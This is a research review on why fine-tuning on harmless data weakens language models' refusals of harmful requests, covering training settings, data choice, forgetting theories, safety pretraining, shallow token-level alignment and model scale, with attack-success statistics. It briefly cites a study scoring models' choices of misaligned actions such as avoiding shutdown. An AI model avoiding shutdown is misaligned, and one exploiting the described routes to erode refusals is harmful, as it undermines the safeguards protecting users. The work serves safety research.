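Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) asked in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* whether poor training settings cause much of the reported safety loss. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data while varying the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which sums gradients over several batches before each update and so acts like a larger batch. Because the model learns more slowly with gentler settings, they also trained for more epochs.

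The table compares ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with the best settings found, and a method that averages the weights during training. An attack on AdvBench counts as successful if the reply contains no refusal phrase. The conversation score comes from MT-Bench, a test of general instruction following scored from 1 to 10.

| Data | Training | ASR | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Ordinary | 15.96% | 4.46 |
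| Dolly | Tuned settings | 4.62% | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Ordinary | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Tuned settings | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.08% | 5.38 |

Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all helped preserve safety. The tuned settings did slightly better than mixing safety examples into the data, which gave 4.81% on Dolly and 9.81% on Alpaca. A model can therefore keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on thousands of harmless examples, even with no safety examples in the data, if the learning rate is low enough and the batches are large enough.

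This is easy to explain if interference causes the damage, but harder if the damage comes only from what the model learns from the answers, because the examples were the same and the conversation scores were similar. However, MT-Bench doesn't measure how closely a model imitates Dolly's answers, and a model trained more gently may have learned less of whatever weakens refusals.

The tuned settings helped less on WildJailbreak, whose harmful requests are disguised. The attack success rate was 57.5% after ordinary training on Dolly, 48.9% with tuned settings and 37.3% with weight averaging. With tuned settings, the model's score on harmless prompts from the same collection fell from 80.5 to 74.8, so some of its extra safety may have come from refusing more often.

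Weight averaging keeps a running average $\bar\theta$ of the weights:

$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t.$$

Kim and colleagues got the 2.70% in the table with $\beta = 0.25$. The rate was 10.19% with $\beta = 0.01$ and zero with $\beta = 0.4$, but at 0.4 the conversation score dropped to 3.29. Averaging only every fifth step gave a rate of 12.12%. The method also cut the rate from 63.5% to 3.1% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.0% to 1.5% on Phi-3.

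The formula alone can't produce such large effects. With $\beta = 0.25$, the original weights make up only about a millionth of the average after ten steps, so the average is almost identical to the latest weights. The benefit probably depends on a detail the formula leaves out. Kim and colleagues also say the updates use the original model's weights, and pulling the model back towards those weights at every step would keep it close to where it started.

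The choice of fine-tuning data affects safety even at a low learning rate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided Dolly into five subsets by predicted risk and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each at several learning rates. At 10⁻⁵, even the riskiest subset produced an attack success rate of only 13.9%, much lower than at higher rates. But at every learning rate, safety loss decreased steadily from the riskiest subset to the safest.

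### How far the weights move, and in which direction

Kim and colleagues also found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to have higher attack success rates. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the rate was 3.72% with LoRA, which restricts the update, and 9.62% with gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, which halves the distance without changing the direction, seems to have brought the rate below 3%.

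Another test added random noise to the original model's weights. At a standard deviation of 0.004, refusals disappeared while conversation quality declined only slowly. Random noise doesn't train a model to comply, so this is good evidence that refusals are fragile in themselves. The slow decline in conversation quality also suggests that refusals didn't disappear merely because the model was producing nonsense, which would contain no refusal phrases.

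However, the noise was large compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues trained for one epoch on Dolly, which took about 115 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. AdamW could therefore have moved a typical weight by about 0.002 at most, and probably by much less. This raised the harmfulness rate from 0.6% to 12.1%. The comparison is rough because the tests differ, but it suggests that fine-tuning does more damage than random movement over the same distance. Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary forgetting, where updates for the new task were concentrated in directions that the old task was sensitive to.

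The direction of weight changes may also explain why an L2 penalty, a standard way to discourage large changes, barely reduced safety loss. It lowered the attack success rate from 15.96% to 14.42% on Dolly and left it at 18.46% on Alpaca, while reducing conversation quality by 0.65 and 0.85 points, respectively. Because the penalty treats every direction alike, it can limit the total weight change, and hinder learning, while still allowing the small changes that damage refusals most.

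### Fifty thousand examples with almost no damage

In the paper's most surprising result, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a collection of instructions with detailed explanations from GPT-4. After 50,000 ORCA examples, its attack success rate was 0.19% (one request in 520), compared with 18.46% (96 requests) after roughly the same number of Alpaca examples. The ORCA model also had a slightly higher conversation score than the Alpaca model (5.04 versus 4.98), so it is unlikely to have stayed safe because it had learned nothing.

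Kim and colleagues compared each dataset's internal representations with those of a public safety dataset. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, ORCA scored 0.013, Alpaca 0.005 and Dolly 0.002. They doubt that ORCA's higher similarity explains the result, because even 0.013 is extremely low. In a different comparison, Hsiung and colleagues found that refusals were less durable when the original safety data resembled the later task, so similarity doesn't reliably protect refusals.

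A more plausible explanation is that ORCA's answers were closer to what the model would have written. An older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers and Databricks employees wrote Dolly's. Many of these answers are brief, whereas Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to give long explanations. If the model already assigned fairly high probability to ORCA's answers, training on them would have produced smaller gradients and changed the weights less. The forgetting account could then explain the result without treating compliance as special.

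Answer length could also matter by changing which tokens the training concentrates on. Guan and colleagues suggest that very short answers do damage by concentrating training on a reply's opening words. ORCA's long explanations would instead spread the training over hundreds of later tokens.

The ORCA sample may also have contained refusals. GPT-4 declines some requests, and if 1% of the answers were refusals, the model would have been trained on 500 of them. Kim and colleagues call ORCA benign, which doesn't rule this out, because a harmless dataset can still contain refusals. Guan and colleagues removed refusal-like answers from Alpaca and Dolly before their own experiments.

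Counting the refusals in ORCA and measuring how far fine-tuning on it moved the weights would show which explanation is right. If ORCA contained no refusals and fine-tuning on it moved the weights as far as fine-tuning on Alpaca did, the result would rule out the strong version of the forgetting account, in which the size of the update alone determines how much safety is lost.

### When more training adds no harm

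Qi and colleagues had already found that different ways of increasing fine-tuning don't affect safety equally. When they fine-tuned Llama on Alpaca at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the recommended 2 × 10⁻⁵, and with batches of 16 to 64 instead of 128, the harmfulness rate generally rose. Training for more epochs didn't necessarily raise it, even though this adds steps, as smaller batches do.

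They suggest that overfitting made the models worse at giving harmful answers. Their harmfulness rate counts only replies with the maximum score, so it can stay flat or fall when a model complies with more requests but less competently. Kim and colleagues propose instead that a high learning rate damages safety early in training, so later epochs add little further damage. When they lowered the learning rate and trained for more epochs, the attack success rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56%.

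Qi and colleagues also trained both of their models on ten obedient-agent examples, like those in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 7.3% after three epochs to 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama's was already 54.2% after three epochs, then rose to 72.1% after five and fell to 68.2% after ten. These examples aren't typical benign data, but the same dataset produced a steep curve in one model and a plateau in the other over the same epochs. A flat curve is therefore hard to interpret without measurements from early in training.

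*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) also reports that successful jailbreaks rose by similar amounts after anywhere from one to five epochs of training. The training data were again unusual, since they were another model's responses, collected to prevent jailbreaks. The loss on held-out examples stopped falling after two epochs, which suggests that the models had by then learned most of what they could from the data.

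The number of steps also predicts harm poorly when the dataset is very small. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 outliers from Dolly with batch sizes of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. Over five epochs, a batch size of 2 gives 250 steps and a batch size of 20 gives 25, but harm peaked at batch sizes between 10 and 20. Harm rose with the learning rate but levelled off above 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Harm peaked at 50 to 100 outlier examples and then gradually declined as more were added. These results can't show the effect of changing only the number of examples, because the examples came from a ranked list. Each larger dataset added examples that the method ranked as less dangerous, so the average example became milder as the number grew.

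A comparison with random examples is more useful. Training on a random sample of 100 Alpaca examples gave a harm score of 1.13 out of 5, and training on the full dataset, which is about 500 times larger, gave only 1.38. The outliers gave 3.47. For Dolly, the scores were 1.21 for the random sample, 1.61 for the full dataset and 3.71 for the outliers. Choosing outliers therefore raised the harm score much more than using the full dataset did. This favours the content account, unless the outliers' large gradients also moved the weights much further.

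Additional harmless training can make a damaged model safer. Guan and colleagues took a model that had been trained on 100 outliers and fine-tuned it on 2,000 questions and answers about clinical notes. The resulting model was safer at higher learning rates, with a harm score of 3.39 at 5 × 10⁻⁶, 3.20 at 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.78 at 2 × 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting of the harmful behavior. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado saw a related effect when the attack success rate fell midway through some sequences of harmless tasks. Interference can undo recent damage as well as safety training, so safety loss need not increase with every further step.

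### From a shrinking margin to a sudden failure

The attack success rate is also an uneven measure of damage, because it changes only when a model switches from refusing to complying. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal margin is above zero, and its margins on harmful requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. If fine-tuning lowers every margin by $c$, then

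$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c-6}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

| Drop in every margin | ASR | Increase from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | – |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.1 points |
| 4 | 15.9% | 13.6 points |
| 6 | 50.0% | 34.1 points |
| 8 | 84.1% | 34.1 points |
| 10 | 97.7% | 13.6 points |

The first drop of 2 in the margins barely raises the attack success rate, but a later drop of the same size adds 34 percentage points. In this example, ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly (15.96%) would correspond to a drop of 4.0, the tuned settings (4.62%) to a drop of 2.6 and weight averaging (2.70%) to a drop of 2.1. The tuned settings would therefore reduce the drop by only about a third, even though they cut the attack success rate by 71%. Real margins may not follow this distribution, but the example shows why a low attack success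 rate after gentle fine-tuning doesn't mean that refusals are nearly as secure as before.

The same arithmetic may explain why attack success rose abruptly in experiments by Wang, Hu and colleagues. In their 1,000-example datasets, most of the increase came after the share of refusal-prone prompts passed 70%. Adding up to 2,000 ordinary maths or dialogue examples to 1,000 refusal-prone ones lowered the average harm score, but the attack success rate stayed at 79% or higher in all but one mixture. This would be expected if most margins were already well below zero, because a partial recovery would then change few replies.

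A small amateur study measured the refusal margin directly in a toy transformer trained to perform one ordinary task and to refuse certain inputs. The author then trained it on an unrelated task in three runs that were identical except for tiny differences in computation. The average margin started at about 10 and shrank smoothly in every run, halving every 40 to 150 steps. But the network stopped refusing after 210 steps in one run, 300 in another and 2,000 in the third.

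The exponential decline of the refusal margin may explain why networks start to comply at different times. With a half-life of 100 steps, a margin of 10 falls to 1.25 after 300 steps and 0.16 after 600, approaching zero without crossing it. Once the margin is that small, minor fluctuations determine when the network starts to comply. In a control experiment whose new task used a separate vocabulary, the margin shrank by about 36%, but two of the three networks continued to refuse, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the damage to those two.

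The toy network differs from a language model in important ways. Its ordinary skill failed within 20 steps, long before its refusals did. But in the models that Kim and colleagues studied, refusals usually suffer more than general abilities. The experiment shows that gradual internal damage can cause abrupt failures, but not how often this happens in real models.

### Testing the fourth-power law

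Under Springer and colleagues' fourth-power law, doubling the number of steps at a constant learning rate should multiply safety loss by 16. If, from the start of fine-tuning, the task gradient points partly towards the directions that refusals depend on, their theory instead predicts that safety loss grows with the square of training time, so doubling the steps should multiply it by only 4.

No published experiment has tested this difference. Springer and colleagues measured harm only at the end of each run, so we can't tell from their results whether damage grew with the second power, the fourth power or neither.

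The law can describe only the beginning of training. If the safety loss rose by 0.01 in the first 50 steps, then under the law, the increase would be 0.16 after 100 steps, 2.56 after 200 and an absurd 168,000 or so after 3,200. The formal result is a lower bound that holds up to some unspecified time, so a plateau after several epochs neither contradicts nor supports it.

Saturation is the most natural reason for the growth to stop. The proof uses the gradient and curvature at the start of fine-tuning, but the gradient shrinks as the model learns the new task. The weights then change more slowly and stop drifting towards the sensitive directions. This could explain flat curves over many epochs, including those of Qi and colleagues.

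A falling learning rate can flatten the curve within a run. The theory measures training time as steps multiplied by learning rate, so if the rate falls linearly to zero, the model has completed 75% of its training time by the halfway step. The second half of the run then increases the safety loss by a factor of $(4/3)^4$, or about 3.2, instead of the 16 expected at a constant rate. But doubling the length of the run and stretching the schedule to match still doubles the total training time. A falling rate therefore can't explain why a separate, longer run does no more damage than a shorter one.

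The upper limit on the attack success rate explains only plateaus near 100%. Llama's harmfulness rate after one epoch of Alpaca was 16.1%, far below that limit. The rate would level off there only if the margins stopped falling, or if the remaining requests had much larger margins than the requests the model had already begun to answer.

For the same reason, a ratio of attack success rates can't test the law. If safety loss grows with the fourth power of time, the theory implies that margins fall roughly with the square of time. In the numerical example, suppose margins have fallen by 1 after 100 steps, 4 after 200 and 16 after 400. The attack success rate would be 0.6%, 15.9% and almost 100%. The first doubling of the steps multiplies the rate by about 26 and the second by about 6, even though the margins follow the same law.

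The toy network's margin has a constant half-life, so it falls fastest at the start, whereas the theory predicts a slow fall that then accelerates. A fast initial fall fits a new task that conflicts with refusals from the first step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen3-8B did lose safety slowly and then suddenly, but a steadily falling margin could produce the same behavior.

A direct test would fine-tune a model at a constant learning rate and measure the loss on a fixed set of refusals after, say, 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps. The curvature theory would be supported if each increase in loss were 16 times the previous one, while ratios near 4 would point to direct conflict. Repeating the test with Alpaca and ORCA would also show whether ORCA does less damage from the start or whether its damage only levels off sooner.

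## Whether refusals are lost because they were learned late

According to the forgetting explanation, refusals are fragile because models learn them late and weakly. This combines three claims: models learn refusals after nearly everything else, they learn them from little data, and this training changes only the first few words of a reply. Experiments can test these claims separately, because a developer could teach refusals early with few examples, or last with millions.

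### Swapping the order of two tasks

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on a capability task and a safety task, one after the other, in both orders. The capability task consisted of questions about school science or common sense. In the safety task, the model labelled statements as toxic, answered questions designed to expose social bias, or responded to criticism of an unsafe remark. The table shows how many points of accuracy each task lost when it came first, with the capability task's loss before the slash and the safety task's after it.

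| Capability task | Toxicity labels | Bias questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 0.1 / 6.9 | 1.0 / 43.5 | 0.4 / 3.2 |
| Common sense | −0.1 / 4.0 | 16.9 / 46.9 | 0.0 / 0.8 |
| Common sense 2.0 | 9.3 / 38.1 | 7.4 / 13.5 | −1.0 / 4.4 |

The safety task lost more than the capability task in all nine pairs, with average losses of 17.9 and 3.8 points. Part of this is due to recency. Accuracy on the bias questions was 97.7% when they came last and 54.6% when science questions followed, and two tasks unrelated to safety could show the same pattern.

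The asymmetry between the tasks doesn't show that safety is special, because some capability scores were already too close to chance to fall far. The second common-sense test has yes-or-no answers, and the model scored only 61% on it before the next task, about 11 points better than guessing. Training on toxicity labels removed 84% of that margin. In the reverse order, training on the common-sense test removed 92% of the toxicity task's margin. When the common-sense test was paired with the bias questions instead, the asymmetry reversed on this scale: the common-sense test lost 67% of its margin and the bias questions lost 21%.

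Pretraining had probably already taught the model much of the science, so the capability tasks may have relied on older and better-practised knowledge. Another explanation, suggested by Ung and colleagues, is that the loss curved more sharply after training on the toxicity and bias tasks than after training on the capability tasks. The dialogue task also concerns safety, but it had low curvature and was hardly forgotten. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting across the six tasks. That is a small sample, but sharp curvature would make any skill easy to forget, whether or not it concerned safety.

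Forgetting also varied among social groups. Accuracy on statements about Muslims fell the most after all three capability tasks, by 5 to 10 points more than the average. The training data had equal numbers of examples for each group, so a shortage of examples can't explain this. Equal coverage in safety data therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the uneven losses that Qi, Zeng and colleagues found across kinds of harmful request.

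None of these tasks involves refusing a request. Safety training also comes after pretraining, so if models simply lost their oldest skills first, fine-tuning should damage general knowledge before it damages refusals. For refusals to be lost because they were learned late, models would have to lose their newest skills first.

### Whether what is learned first lasts longest

Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, found such a rule in image classifiers. They trained ten networks on half the classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and then on the other half. For each image $x$ with label $y$, they measured learning speed as the share of the $E$ training epochs after which the network classified it correctly:

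$$\text{speed}(x,y) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \mathbb{1}[f_e(x)=y].$$

Here $f_e$ is the network after epoch $e$, and the bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The networks usually retained the images they had learned quickly and forgot those they had learned slowly. The correlation between learning speed and retention was 0.995, apparently after averaging over groups of images, which hides much of the scatter. Replay helped the networks retain some of the images they had learned more slowly, but they still retained the fastest-learned images best.

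However, every image from the first task was in the training data from the first epoch, so the images learned late were difficult ones, not ones introduced late. By this measure refusals should be fairly durable, since a few hundred examples can teach a base model to refuse most harmful requests. The finding might instead imply that refusals of blunt requests outlast refusals of cleverly disguised ones.

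*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) varied the order of teaching a simple rule and its exceptions. Networks that learned the rule first kept it when they later learned the exceptions, but networks that learned the exceptions first did not keep them in the same way after training on the rule. Refusing is arguably an exception to the rule that an assistant answers what people ask, and benign fine-tuning trains the model further on that rule. If this analogy holds, teaching refusals earlier won't be enough to protect them.

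### Teaching safety during pretraining

A more direct test is to move safety data into pretraining and then fine-tune the finished model on harmless data. *Safety Pretraining* did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models. All went through instruction tuning with the same two safety datasets, which brought their attack success rates close to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems.

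| Pretraining data | ASR after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text and harmful text rewritten with warnings and context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts on moral education | 20.0% |

Adding tags that mark harmful passages lowered the rate further, to about 8%. But the tags are meant to be used with a special decoding method that discards continuations likely to lead to a tag, and *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as much less effective without it. The 20.0% rate is therefore a better estimate of the effect of the texts alone.

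Pretraining on these texts roughly halved the ASR after fine-tuning, but this may be because the models saw more safety data, not because they saw it earlier. Every model had the same safety examples during instruction tuning, but the more durable ones had also seen a large amount of safety text during pretraining, drawn from a collection of over 100 billion tokens of rewritten material. The same problem affects a comparison of the tags, which gave an ASR of about 8% when the researchers used them in pretraining and about 30% when they used them only in instruction tuning.

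In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the kinds of data fixed and introduced the safety material at the start of pretraining, after 20%, after 60%, or never. Until then, they used only safe text. With ordinary decoding, the model that started at 20% was the safest after maths fine-tuning. The model that started at 0% had the same kinds of data for the remaining 80% of pretraining, so the extra safety material in the first fifth seems to have brought no benefit. But with the special decoding method, starting at 0% worked best.

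Sam and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier start also means more safety data, but argue that timing must matter too because safety didn't increase steadily with the amount. That is fair, though for the same reason their results don't support a simple rule that earlier is better. A cleaner experiment would place a fixed block of refusals, say ten billion tokens, at the beginning, middle or end of pretraining.

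Even the last part of pretraining may be early enough. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They tested it on scenarios that offered an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. With a prompt asking for good behavior, the model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model that had the same instruction and preference training but not the added documents. Adding such documents only in the final 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. These tests measure choices between two written options, so the result may not apply to refusals.

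Li and colleagues inserted a short verdict, "Safe" or "Unsafe", after every passage of up to about 100 words in one model's pretraining text, so that the model would learn to check its own writing. They taught a second model to write these verdicts only after pretraining. Both models stayed safe after maths fine-tuning, so learning the habit late was no visible disadvantage under benign fine-tuning. They differed only after training on openly harmful data, which quickly erased the habit in the model that had learned it late.

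However, for both models, the researchers mixed about 30 examples from the earlier instruction tuning into the fine-tuning data and changed the chat format so that each reply began with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these aids, the ASR of the model that had learned the habit in pretraining rose from 0% to 20.75%. Much of the protection evidently came from a little replay and a reminder to perform the check. It would be useful to know how the model that learned the habit late performs without them.

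### Whether models spring back to their pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory based on the quantity of data. They treat a language model as a compression program. A text to which the model gives a high probability needs only a short code, with an expected length of

$$\sum_t -\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

bits, where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. This is also the loss that pretraining minimises. A model of limited size can't compress every dataset equally well, and it saves the most bits overall by favouring the largest.

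Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller safety data, and $D_3$ a still smaller new dataset. Write $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, after adjusting for their different scales. The theorem states that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the two sides agree up to a constant factor. If there are a thousand times as much pretraining data as safety data, adding new data disturbs what the model learned from the safety data roughly a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring, which stands for the smaller dataset, stretches much further. They call this property elasticity.

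The proof assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, so the result depends on their sizes and not on the order in which the model learned them. But in real fine-tuning the model no longer sees the pretraining data, and the loss doesn't reward it for compressing that data. The theory therefore doesn't explain what would pull the model back toward its pretrained behavior during fine-tuning. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

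Elasticity, unlike ordinary forgetting, predicts that a fine-tuned model will return towards its pretrained behavior, and not just drift away from refusing. To test this, researchers fine-tuned base models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a version after each part. They then trained earlier versions on answers written by later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. This may mean that models resist leaving their pretrained state. But the two directions used different target texts, so it may also mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers.

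In another test, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline later levelled off. The initial decline was also faster in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this rebound as a restoring force that grows as alignment moves the model further from its pretrained state.

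The faster decline can be explained without elasticity. A safer model assigns unsafe answers a lower probability, so training on them produces larger gradients. These tests also used data that directly oppose the safety training, unlike the data in benign fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues trained their models further on benign data, they found no elasticity of the kind Ji and colleagues predict.

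*When Safety Routing Breaks* also reports results that fit poorly with any simple rule about the amount of safety training. Extra safety training did not reliably make Llama's refusals more or less durable. One would expect it to make them more durable if they were lost for lack of data, while the rebound experiments suggest it would make them less durable.

### Refusals in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training takes a shortcut by mainly changing the model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply. If the reply begins with "I can't", a refusal follows, but if it begins with "Sure, here is", little in the later predictions stops the model from complying.

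This would help to explain why harmless data are so damaging, since fine-tuning would need to change only a few predictions to disable a refusal. To test the idea, the team designed a fine-tuning loss that limits how much the model's predictions of the first tokens can change and leaves later ones freer to change. Models trained with this loss kept more of their safety under fine-tuning attacks. The loss did not change when models had learned to refuse or how many refusals they had seen, so the result is evidence specifically that refusals are lost because they depend on the first few tokens. Still, Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the paper, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for robust defences but not sufficient.

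*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama chat model with its base model on harmful requests. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token predictions was about 1.8 at the start of the reply and fell to about 0.5 at later positions. Training therefore changed the start of the reply most, but it changed later positions too. Some of the change must come from learning to chat in general, because the two models differ in more than safety training.

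Bach and colleagues attribute the pattern to the way models learn from text. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a change to an early token affects many later predictions, and training on those predictions feeds back to the early position. A late token influences little besides its own prediction. They also argue that the training signal for late tokens weakens because it passes through longer chains of dependence. Safety training would then end before it had finished changing the later positions, which they call incomplete learning.

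A simpler effect probably also contributes, because training pushes hardest on words to which the model gives a low probability. If the model gives the correct next token a probability $p$, the loss pushes up that token's score with a strength of $1-p$. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, and gives each later word 99% because the rest is easy to guess once the refusal has begun. The loss then pushes 95 times as hard on the first word as on each later one (0.95 against 0.01). Training on complete refusals also never shows the model how to stop after it has begun to comply.

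To check whether the unfinished learning matters, Bach and colleagues started replies to harmful requests with four compliant tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then complied 47.5% of the time. When they penalised tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, the rate dropped to 0.2%, with little change in general ability. This shows a weakness in the later parts of replies, but it doesn't test benign fine-tuning.

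Teaching safety late also doesn't inevitably make it thin. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a staged version. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. Both versions take place after pretraining, so the method must account for at least some of the difference in depth.

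Depth alone may not protect a safeguard, however. The model that Li and colleagues trained to check itself learned to do so early, from 100 billion tokens of text, and at regular intervals throughout a reply. After maths fine-tuning, it still answered about a fifth of harmful requests when it did not have the two aids. The researchers say that the model can refuse as long as it performs the check, which suggests that the maths training mainly made the model less likely to start it.

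### Other habits that models learn late

If refusals are lost because they were learned late, other habits learned late should fade at a similar rate when fine-tuning doesn't practise them. None of the experiments described here tracks both refusals and a comparable harmless habit through the same fine-tuning. The closest evidence is mixed. In Guan and colleagues' experiments, conversation quality, which is also learned largely late, fell even when refusals stayed intact. More commonly, refusals decline more than general abilities do, but this is weak evidence about lateness because general abilities are both learned earlier and practised more.

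Formatting is a poor comparison for refusals, even though a chat model's formatting habits may also be incompletely learned. Bach and colleagues found that the tokens a base model still favours over its chat version are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. But every answer in a fine-tuning dataset has some format, so if a model stops using bulleted lists after training on plain paragraphs, it has learned a different habit from the data rather than lost one for lack of practice.

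A better comparison would be a habit that the fine-tuning data neither reinforce nor contradict. For instance, developers could teach a model to add a metric conversion when asked about an old unit of length, with the same number of examples as for refusals and at the same stage of training. They could make sure the model had learned both habits equally firmly, fine-tune it on maths problems that mention no such units, and track the loss on both. If the conversions disappeared as quickly as the refusals, late learning and lack of practice would explain both well. If the conversions lasted much longer, the explanation would have to involve something particular to refusing, such as its conflict with the habit of answering.

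## Whether larger models forget their refusals less

If models forget refusals like any other skill, size should protect refusals as much as it protects other previously learned skills. Several studies have found that large pretrained networks forget less than small ones. Yet harmless fine-tuning has weakened refusals in large commercial models such as GPT-4.1, and Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo lost more safety than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-7b-Chat. Refusals may be an exception, or size may protect against forgetting less than those studies suggest.

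### Scale and ordinary forgetting

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from Ramasesh and others, who reported in 2022 that larger pretrained models forget less. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes their tentative explanation that hidden representations become more orthogonal with scale, so training on one task would disturb another less. It also cites work that attributes pretrained models' resistance to forgetting to flatter regions of the loss. Low curvature would shrink the second-order term in the expansion of the safety loss.

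According to *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), earlier experiments found that larger networks forget less if they are pretrained but not if they are trained from scratch, and in other experiments the benefit disappeared with longer training. The paper's own results suggest that the effect of scale depends on how much a network changes its internal features as it learns.

In 2023, Luo and others tested language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and got a different result. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) reports that forgetting in that study became more severe with size, but *RL's Razor* (2025) cites the same study as evidence that forgetting diminishes. A larger model usually starts with higher scores, so it can lose more points before it reaches the level of guessing. Measuring forgetting by points lost can therefore make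 a larger model look more forgetful.

Later work measured the loss on pretraining text, which avoids that problem. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) predicts forgetting from the size of the model, the number of fine-tuning tokens and the share of pretraining data mixed back in. When the new data were research papers, the smallest models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones kept more. But larger models forgot more when forgetting was measured by the computing time that had gone into the lost progress, because each bit of progress takes more computing time in a large model.

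*A Deafening Silence* (2026) found an even steeper decline in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. It measured forgetting in nats, the unit of the training loss. An increase of 1 nat means the probability of the correct next token has fallen by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Forgetting was 3.1 nats in the 160-million-parameter model at its peak learning rate, and 0.10 nats in the 12-billion-parameter model.

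However, the paper attributes this decline to the amount of training each model received for its size. The usual amount seems to have been 40 million tokens, which is one token for every 4 parameters in the smallest model and one for every 300 in the largest. Larger models also forgot when trained on more tokens, so the paper describes their forgetting as deferred rather than absent.

### Why the conclusions differ

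A simple power law shows how a large model can forget less in one experiment and just as much in another. Suppose that forgetting is

$$F = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{N^{\alpha}},$$

where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. On a fixed dataset, a model ten times as large forgets less by a factor of $10^{\alpha}$. But it forgets just as much as the small one if it trains on $10^{\alpha/\beta}$ times as many tokens. When $\alpha = \beta$, only the number of tokens per parameter matters.

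That special case doesn't quite fit the Pythia results. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 400 million tokens of code, about one token per parameter, forgot 1.27 nats. The smallest model forgot more than twice as much, apparently with a quarter of a token per parameter. Its peak learning rate may explain the difference, in which case the size of the updates matters at least as much as the number of tokens.

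Researchers can also compare models once they have learned the new task equally well. *RL's Razor* did this with supervised fine-tuning on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but no model of any size reached high accuracy on the new task without losing a substantial part of those abilities. In a smaller experiment with image classifiers, the same paper found that the training steps that changed a network's predictions most also tended to be the ones that moved it most directly towards forgetting. A large model may therefore forget little on an easy dataset because it already gives most of the answers and training hardly changes it.

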